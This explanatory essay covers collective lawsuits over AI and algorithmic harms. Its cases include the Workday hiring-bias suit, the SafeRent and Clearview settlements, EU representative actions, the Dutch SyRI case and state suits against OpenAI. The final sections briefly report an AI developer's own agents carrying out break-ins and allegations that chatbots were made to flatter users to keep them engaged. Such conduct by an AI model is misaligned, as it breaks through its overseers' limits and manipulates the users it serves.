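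Together the 5,000 can prove how much harm the lender did. If each of the 1,000 wrongful rejections cost the applicant $3,000, the total is $3 million, and a court could give each of the 5,000 people $600. David Rosenberg proposed such a system for victims of toxic chemicals in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). The lender would pay for exactly the damage it caused. But 4,000 people would receive money for a rejection they would have got anyway, and the other 1,000 would recover only a fifth of their loss.

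Courts have mostly refused to do this in injury cases. In *Dukes* the Supreme Court also rejected a plan to calculate the women's back pay from a sample, calling it "Trial by Formula". But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let a class of workers use statistics that any one of them could have used when suing alone. Employment law comes closest to Rosenberg's idea. In *United States v. City of Miami* (1999), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to divide the value of the lost promotions among the police officers who had been eligible for them. A court could treat applicants rejected by biased hiring software in the same way.

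Sometimes a group has suffered a measurable loss although no single member has. Suppose a developer trains a language model on the books of 50,000 little-known authors without permission. Removing any one author's book would not make the model worse, so the developer can say it earned nothing from that author, but removing all the books might make the model impossible to sell. American class actions combine claims that people already have, so these authors could not recover the developer's profits together unless a court stretched existing law or a legislature changed it.

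### Mobley v. Workday

The federal laws that bar employers from discriminating by race, age and disability count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin relied on those words to reject Workday's defence that it only supplied software. She ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed over to it the job of rejecting applicants, which employers normally do themselves.

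The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) distinguishes Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the employer, not the spreadsheet company, has made the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others.

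Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that employers who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without the agency theory, it seemed nobody would be liable for it.

Lin dismissed two of Mobley's other theories. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also found that Mobley had not given facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning unequal effects whatever the motive. Lin allowed them partly because employers in many industries had rejected Mobley, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.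 Mobley still has to prove that the tools are biased.

The age claim is a collective action under the federal age discrimination law, not a Rule 23 class action. Collective actions resemble class actions, except that each person has to opt in. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. At that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations.

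Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in that period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejects this objection: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined. Even if only 10 million people were eligible, about one in 670 of them joined. In a class action for damages, everyone eligible would have been a member unless they opted out.

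Workday also wanted to exclude people who were not qualified for the jobs. Lin reasoned that an applicant who seeks an injunction has been injured if she had to compete on unequal terms, even if she would not have got the job. Lin accepted that qualifications could matter later, when the court considers damages.

The law behind the age claim is disputed. HR Dive reports that two federal appeal courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue over disparate impact by age. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends because she thought an appeal would not end the case any sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). If a higher court eventually agrees with Workday, the 15,000 will lose their federal claim.

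That would make California's employment law more important. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under that law from people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there, because they allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were.

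Mobley can expect less government help than he had at first. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, supported him early in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

His own lawyers have also been a problem. A week before the January 2026 deadline for requesting a class, they asked for six more months, saying Workday had been slow to hand over documents. The judge said evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson's *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class* (2026)). The judge's comment matters because Rule 23 requires the lawyers to represent absent members adequately. The lawyers disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation,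 the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, might join them (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)).

They filed their request on 14 September 2026. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, says people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. The figure comes from the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness. It covers all applicants, including those the AI never scored.

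On 10 November Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments from the two filings. Workday says the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. In effect, Workday is arguing that this case is like *Dukes*, with hundreds of employers in place of the store managers.

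Lin could answer part of this by certifying a separate class for each feature. Workday's evidence about causation may be harder to overcome. The company says 112 of the employers had switched on at least one of the features, nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. So a rejection, even one sent in the middle of the night, does not show that AI was responsible.

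Those 500 employers could also help the plaintiffs. If older applicants did worse than younger ones only where the features were on, that would be good evidence of bias. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation dates to estimate ages.

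Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. That would be a serious gap, but the applicants cannot look up their scores. Lin noted in 2025 that Workday stores the applications and could, with its customers' consent, identify the scores that one of its features gave.

She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually or give up. If she refuses to certify the other classes, the named plaintiffs can continue alone, but Workday will face a handful of claims instead of potentially millions.

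### SafeRent and Clearview AI

Companies often settle after a judge certifies a class, and sometimes before. The judge must then decide whether the settlement is fair to class members who did not help negotiate it.

Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had good references and a government housing voucher that would cover much of the rent. The landlord rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She sued with other renters, alleging that the score counted old debts but not vouchers, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, much as Workday argues that employers do. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in November 2024.

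SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords nationwide a score for applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the scoring method. The class covered only renters in Massachusetts, so most of the people who gained from the new rule were not in it. Landlords can still judge applicants by their credit and court records, and applicants without vouchers still get a score.

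The Clearview AI settlement gave class members a financial claim on the company but did not change its product. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search tool that it sells to police forces. People across the country sued, some under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The company could not have paid the damages it risked owing, so the class accepted a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million at the time. Members receive money if Clearview is sold, lists its shares or goes into liquidation. Alternatively, a court-appointed person can demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue from the settlement's final approval until September 2027.

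A judge approved the Clearview settlement in March 2025, over objections from more than 20 state attorneys general that class members might receive nothing and that Clearview could carry on as before. The settlement also gives class members a reason to want Clearview to succeed, because their stake in the company is worth more if it sells more searches of their faces. But a large verdict might have bankrupted the company and left the class with very little. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already stopped Clearview from selling access to its database to most private businesses.

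### Do lawyers gain more than members?

Critics often say that class actions mainly benefit lawyers. In the SafeRent case, about $1.1 million of the $2.275 million went to legal fees and costs. The lawyers' share in the Clearview case is 39 per cent of whatever the class receives. Those shares are unusually high. Brian Fitzpatrick's *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (2010) covers 688 settlements from 2006 and 2007, in which lawyers received about 15 per cent of nearly $33 billion. Large shareholder suits accounted for most of that money, and lawyers usually take a bigger percentage of smaller settlements.

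A bigger problem is that most members never claim their money. The Federal Trade Commission found in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) that in the median settlement it studied only 9 per cent did. If the 100,000 tenants in the earlier example won in full, the damages would be $30 million. The lawyers would get $7.5 million and each tenant $225. But if only 9 per cent of the tenants claimed, they would collect about $2 million in total, just over a quarter of the lawyers' share. Depending on the settlement, the rest might go to the tenants who did claim, to a charity or back to the company.

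Judges can reject settlements that favor lawyers over class members. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), a settlement would have given buyers of a joint supplement $865,284 and their lawyers nearly $2 million. A federal appeals court rejected it and said that fees should depend on what class members actually receive.

Myriam Gilles and Gary Friedman argue in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth* (2006) that critics are wrong to focus on who receives the money, because a class action over small losses exists to make the company pay for the harm it did. Their argument works only if the company cannot keep what members fail to claim. It also does not justify settlements that cost the company little and leave its conduct unchanged. The SafeRent lawyers took a large share of a small settlement, but they also won a rule that helps renters who will never file a claim.

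### Arbitration clauses

Many companies use their terms of service to avoid class actions. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it usually comes with a class waiver, in which the customer agrees to bring any claim alone.

Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T because it charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts generally refused to enforce class action waivers in consumer contracts when the sums at stake were small. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode that rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a waiver against a restaurant that had shown it would need an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to pursue a claim worth at most $38,549. In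 *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), it enforced waivers against employees who wanted to sue together over pay.

A class waiver therefore reduces *N* to one, which makes nearly every small claim too expensive to be worth bringing. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned such waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, but Congress repealed the ban before companies had to comply.

AI developers use these clauses too. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users required arbitration and barred class actions, though new users could opt out within 30 days. A company has to make sure that people see such terms. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a class action over automatic renewals of Grok subscriptions because the notice on xAI's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

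Lawyers for consumers and workers also use arbitration clauses against the companies that write them. To persuade courts that arbitration is fair, companies usually agree to pay most of the fees. In a mass arbitration, a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once, and the company owes a fee for each. DoorDash, a food delivery company, faced fees of about $1,900 for each of roughly 5,000 couriers, or about $9.5 million before any arbitrator had considered a claim. It asked to resolve the dispute through a class settlement instead. In February 2020 a federal judge remarked on the irony of DoorDash seeking the class procedure it had denied its workers, and ordered it to arbitrate.

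Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 claims for people who said its voice assistant, Alexa, had recorded them without permission. Customers could then bring class actions again.

A company owes arbitration fees whether or not the claims against it are any good, so a law firm that signs up enough people can force the company to settle even weak ones. Companies have responded by rewriting their arbitration clauses. OpenAI's 2024 terms grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50, which reduces the fees. Courts have struck down some companies' rewritten clauses. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeal court refused to enforce rules under which a few test cases would in practice have decided everyone else's claims.

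An arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it. Most renters SafeRent scored, and most people whose faces are in Clearview's database, never signed anything with either company. Job applicants are more likely to be bound, because some employers put an arbitration clause in the application form, and in some states the company that supplied the hiring software can try to rely on it too.

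## Group claims in Europe and other countries

In an American class action, an injured person like Derek Mobley asks a judge to let him represent everyone else. In most of Europe, an organisation represents the group instead. It is usually a consumer association and doesn't need to have suffered any harm itself. This is called a representative action, and the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), requires every member state to offer one. By September 2026 only Spain had not finished writing the directive into national law, according to *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer groups.

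### Who may sue, and for what

Governments approve the organisations that can sue, which the Directive calls qualified entities. To sue in another EU country, an organisation must be a solvent non-profit that has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year. It must also be independent of any business with an interest in the case and publish its sources of funding. For domestic suits, each country sets its own criteria and may approve a group for a single case. Mondaq reports that Ireland lists five organisations, including Digital Rights Ireland and the Austrian privacy group noyb.

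A qualified entity can seek an injunction without any consumer's permission and without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. A European consumer group could therefore seek an order against false alerts like those in *TransUnion* without showing that anyone outside the company had seen them.

Group claims for compensation are harder because consumers have to decide whether to take part. Each country chooses whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. France kept opt-in when it rewrote its law on group actions in April 2025, according to Houthoff's *Class Action Survey Update Belgium France Germany* (2026). Bulgaria also chose opt-in, and its courts must drop a compensation claim if fewer than ten people join. Dutch law generally includes residents unless they opt out.

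### The injunction against Snap's chatbot

In 2024, the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, sued Snap over My AI, a chatbot that runs on ChatGPT in Snapchat, a messaging app open to anyone over 12. Before their first chat, users had to accept a notice saying that Snap could use what they told the chatbot to personalise their experience, including advertisements. The federation argued that this was not valid consent.

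The regional court in Cologne agreed on 17 September 2026 (date from Föhlisch, *LG Köln*). Snap had argued that users volunteered sensitive information. The judges said it made no difference who raised the subject, because European law requires explicit consent before a company uses information about someone's health, religion or sexuality (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*, 2026).

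In *33 O 120/24* (2026), the Landgericht Köln barred Snap from relying on that notice to use the chats for advertising. It also barred Snap from preselecting "alcohol" and "gambling" as advertising topics for minors. Each breach can cost Snap up to €250,000. Snap plans to challenge the ruling, but vzbv can enforce the injunction in the meantime if it provides €20,000 as security.

Nobody had to show that an advertisement had harmed a particular teenager. But the case took more than two years. The order changes what Snap does with the conversations but not how the chatbot behaves in them. The users get no money. Snap has to pay the costs of the case and €242.99 to vzbv, presumably for a warning letter.

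### Claiming compensation over personal data

The Snap case relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which covers group claims in Article 80. A person can authorise a non-profit to complain or sue on their behalf and, where national law allows, to claim compensation. Countries may also let non-profits act without anyone's authority, but Article 80 does not mention compensation in that case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that German law could not let vzbv sue over data protection without instructions from users. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2022.

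A post on the blog Transformative Private Law concludes that compensation under the GDPR always requires a mandate from the injured person. If so, Dutch privacy suits on behalf of everyone who has not opted out may be able to win injunctions but not damages.

Those suits can also be delayed by disputes over whether the claimant may represent the group. In 2020 a foundation called The Privacy Collective sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of around ten million Dutch internet users, claiming up to €5 billion over profiles built from their browsing. It offered anonymous "likes" on its website as evidence of support. In July 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the foundation had to connect the likes to real people before relying on them. After six years, the courts were still deciding whether it could represent the group. BEUC reports that the first court takes 554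 days on average to settle that question in Dutch collective actions.

Claimants must also prove damage. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, although even slight damage can be enough. A person who never learned that a company had profiled her may have trouble proving damage.

A suit against Meta in Germany will test these rules on an AI developer. In May 2025 a regional consumer association asked a Cologne appeal court to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The association lost, partly because the judges saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, also failed to get a ban, as MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects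 block* reported.

SOMI filed a new claim, for damages, on 23 February 2026. According to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026), SOMI also wants better safeguards for minors and for adults whose data Meta used for AI, and it calls the design of Meta's chatbot addictive. According to BEUC, SOMI is asking for up to €7,000 per person, including for people who never had an account but appear in other people's posts. That amount is ambitious, given that Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 in 2024 for Facebook users whose data had leaked.

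### Too little money, or a guard against abuse?

The loser of a compensation case normally pays the winner's costs. Individual consumers are protected from this, but the organisation that sued for them is not. The Directive requires governments to make sure that costs don't stop organisations from suing. It suggests public funding, lower court fees or legal aid, but requires none of these in particular. Bulgaria waived court fees but rejected a fund for claimants. A Bulgarian consumer association, writing in BEUC's newsletter, says the fees were never the main obstacle. An organisation there can win and still have no reliable way to recover what it spent.

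Outside investors can pay for a case in return for a share of the proceeds, but that share is often too small to attract them. More than 5,000 people joined vzbv's suit against Eventim, a ticket seller that had not refunded tickets for cancelled events. The settlement in January 2026 offered each a €20 voucher, or about €100,000 in all. German law caps an investor's share at 10 per cent, which here would have been about €10,000. That would not pay for a statistician to test a developer's software. vzbv can bring such cases largely because the German government funds it.

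Defenders of the limits say they prevent abusive suits. An investor might push for a quick settlement that pays the investor well and consumers little, or finance a suit to damage a rival. The Directive forbids funders to back a case against a competitor and lets judges reject an organisation that its funder controls. According to BEUC, a Portuguese court has asked the Court of Justice whether a consumer group suing 12 banks is independent if a funder pays its board members. Companies also have some reason to worry about the Dutch privacy suits. Sixteen of them have together claimed more than €80 billion, and claims that large can put pressure on a company even if the damage is doubtful.

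The complaint about money holds for compensation claims but is much weaker for injunctions, which need no list of victims or calculation of losses. The loser-pays rule already makes weak cases expensive to bring, and judges have to check settlements. A low cap on the investor's share adds little protection and blocks good claims over small sums along with bad ones. The Directive lets governments decide where unclaimed compensation goes, so they could use it to finance later cases.

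### What Article 110 of the AI Act adds

The Directive covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list (European Commission, *Article 110*, 2024). Since 2 August 2026, qualified entities have been able to sue over breaches of the Act that harm or may harm consumers, according to Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The Act has no rule of its own on group claims, but it gives individuals a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions.

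For now there is not much to sue over. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. Two groups of rules have applied since 2025, and the amendment added a new ban:

- Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices outright, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring.
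- Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models have had to assess serious risks.
- The new ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Its start date is 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

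Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. That duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Before the amendment passed, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the date would not change.

Once the high-risk duties apply, a bank customer with an unfair credit score can benefit from Article 110, but a rejected job applicant may not, because the Directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Transformative Private Law notes that this leaves out workers scored by their employers, students ranked for admission and welfare claimants flagged for fraud. Welfare claimants and drivers in the Netherlands have had to use other laws.

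### SyRI and the Dutch welfare state

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on benefits, taxes, work, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods and did not tell residents when it flagged them. Several civil-rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state. Dutch law lets associations and foundations sue for the interests they exist to protect, so these groups did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused.

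In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so the judges could not check whether it was accurate or discriminated against poor people and migrants. Secrecy usually hurts the people suing, but in this case it weakened the government's defence because the government had to justify intruding into people's private lives.

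The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. But the ruling covered only that system. Rotterdam kept scoring welfare claimants with different software until 2021, and in 2024 parliament passed a law on sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Most of the drivers who sued Uber and Ola were British. They sued in Amsterdam because the companies responsible for their data were based there. A drivers' union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported them. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about important decisions that a computer makes alone. Uber argued that this right did not cover its dismissals of drivers for suspected fraud, because its staff had reviewed those cases.

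In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's argument that people had reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court found that this review was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the dismissals. It also gave drivers a right to information on how software allocated rides and set fares, and on the fraud scores kept by Ola, another ride-hailing company. That October a court made Uber pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not given two dismissed drivers enough information.

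An explanation does not give a driver his job back, though it may help him win a second case. A company can also avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a person genuinely review each one. That review might be worth more than an explanation to a driver who lost his income to a mistake.

### Suing Meta in Kenya

In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, after Facebook posts named him and accused him of supporting rebels. His son Abrham says he had reported the posts to Facebook. In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal organisation, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Nairobi. They allege that Facebook's ranking software spread hateful posts because such posts attract reactions. They want a victims' fund of more than $1 billion and a court order requiring Meta to change the software and hire more moderators.

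They could sue in Kenya because the people who moderated Facebook posts from Ethiopia worked for a contractor in Nairobi. Kenya's constitution also lets people and organisations sue over violations of others' rights. Meta objected that Kenyan courts had no power over it as a foreign company, but in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal had already ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya over working conditions and mass dismissals, although Meta said the contractor had employed them.

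These rulings settle jurisdiction, meaning a court's power over a defendant, and not whether Meta did anything wrong. Jurisdiction can still decide a case, because it affects which law applies. A judge in Nairobi does not have to apply Section 230, the American law that an appeals court in the United States held protected Meta from a comparable claim in February 2025. The daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist in a Charleston church in 2015 brought that claim, blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the killer.

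Enforcing a Kenyan judgment would be harder. Most of Meta's assets are elsewhere, so the plaintiffs might have to ask an American court to enforce any award of damages. Many US states have laws for recognising foreign judgments, but these generally cover only judgments for money. Whether Meta obeyed an order to change its ranking software would depend mainly on how much it wants to keep doing business in Kenya.

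## Suits by state attorneys general and advocacy groups

Kenya's constitution lets people sue over violations of other people's rights. In the United States, public officials bring most suits of that kind. The most important of these officials is the state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, whom voters elect in 43 states. An attorney general can sue a developer without finding a victim who has standing. The arbitration clauses that block class actions do not bind the state, because it never agreed to them.

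### How a state sues for its residents

In the early 1900s, two copper companies in Tennessee released sulphur fumes that killed forests and crops across the border in Georgia. Georgia owned very little of the damaged land, but in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907) the Supreme Court let it sue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state has its own interest in the earth and air of its territory, whoever owns the land. Lawyers call a state's power to sue on this basis *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". One company settled with Georgia. In 1915 the Court limited the other's emissions and appointed a Vanderbilt University professor to inspect its works.

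When a state sues on its residents' behalf, the harm has to reach beyond a few individuals. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of turning away Puerto Rican workers. Only 787 temporary jobs were directly at stake, but the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue because discrimination against some of its people affects the rest. On that reasoning, a state could probably sue over hiring software that rejected a few hundred residents because of their race, but not over one resident's wrong credit score.

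Attorneys general rely more on consumer protection statutes, and every state has one that bans deceptive business practices. A customer who sues usually has to show that the deception caused her a loss, but the state generally has to show only that a company's claims were likely to mislead ordinary people. The state can also demand documents before it sues. If it wins, the court can fine the company for each violation.

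City and county lawyers can use some of these statutes too. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn photographs of women and girls into fake nude pictures. Within a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked users in California. The victims did not have to identify themselves or prove a loss.

The state can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river. A judge can order the defendant to stop and to pay for the clean-up. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed her in a different way from everyone else.

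Courts disagree about whether a product can be a public nuisance. In 2019 a judge ordered the drug company Johnson & Johnson to pay Oklahoma $465 million over its marketing of opioids. Two years later the state's highest court overturned the order, partly because the company had no control over the pills after selling them. California's courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and three companies paid $305 million in 2019. Johnson & Johnson's argument about control would not work well for OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time. A developer that publishes its model's weights could make the argument more convincingly.

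### The social media cases

States spent years suing social media companies before they sued chatbot developers. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, after state investigators posed as children on its apps. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer law and set the penalty at $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. The same week, a Los Angeles jury awarded about $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health as a child.

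In August a federal trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland. On 26 August, about a week into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta put the total at about $18 billion, paid in yearly instalments over a decade, and expected to record a cost of about $10 billion (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026).

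Under-18s now get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent agrees to more. The apps block their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours. Direct messages are exempt from these limits. The apps hide like counts from teenagers by default, but teenagers or their parents have to turn off personalised recommendations and autoplay themselves. Most of the terms last ten years.

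Meta will owe the last $5 billion or so only if its rivals, chiefly TikTok and YouTube, accept similar limits and make comparable payments. Meta would then also tighten its own daily limit. This condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to less restricted apps and gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals.

Meta and the states will jointly choose an outside auditor to check compliance. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, and reports to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the attorneys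 general to notice a failure and act on it.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, complained that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and he compared its time limit to rationing cigarettes. But he liked the section on age checks because it sets targets and requires independent testing (ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026)). Josh Golin of the child-safety group Fairplay wanted Meta to turn off personalised recommendations for teenagers by default. The lack of this default seems the most serious gap, since few people change their settings.

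Civil liberties groups have different objections. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects the age checks to make Meta collect more data about all its users, including adults. She also fears that limits on sexual content could keep teenagers from information about sexuality or reproductive health. She doubts that even users censored under the settlement could challenge it in court (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

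If a state had passed these rules as a law, the companies could have challenged them under the First Amendment, and courts have issued mixed rulings on such challenges. Because Meta agreed to the rules, no judge had to decide whether they violated the First Amendment. Teenagers got the protections sooner as a result, but the states and Meta settled a question about other people's speech between themselves.

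### Nine states and a Canadian province against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit makes ten claims, including consumer deception, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The state accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. A press release from the Florida Attorney General says the state is also seeking damages on behalf of Floridians.

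OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised a federal question because it mentioned the US law on children's online privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida replied that all its claims rested on state law. The judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), after the dispute over where to hold it had taken up most of the summer.

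On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. He also objects to the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of "I". According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such an order and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

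OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Its spokesman said standards should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). The motion was probably not the main reason for the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with break-ins by its own agents. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

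The spokesman's point about a single company is fair, since an order against OpenAI alone would help its competitors. But competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A suit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of making such an agreement (ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A court order or statute covering all of them would avoid both problems.

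On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of making its models flatter users to keep them talking. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The eight states want fines and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

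OpenAI is now defending itself in nine state courts. A win in Kansas would not bind a judge in Iowa. The company cannot easily train one model for Nebraska and another for everyone else, so the strictest order would in effect apply across the country. Florida's case is in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 people, and OpenAI can reasonably ask why a judge there should decide how it trains models used worldwide. The states can answer that Congress has set no rules.

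The request about human values has a more basic weakness, because an injunction must make clear what the company may not do, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. Florida's request for independent guardrails is easier to enforce, since a judge could name the outside body and list what it must check.

British Columbia's case concerns a mass shooting in February 2026 at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from ChatGPT over her conversations, but she opened a second account. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. The province sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained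 committed to working with governments and police.

OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records. An American attorney general could have subpoenaed them, but British Columbia must first sue and survive a motion to dismiss. It also may not be able to sue on its residents' behalf. In 2000 a federal appeal court rejected Mexico's attempt to sue on behalf of Mexican workers at an egg farm in Maine, holding that foreign governments normally cannot bring such suits in American courts. The province would have a stronger case for recovering its own costs, such as replacing the school.

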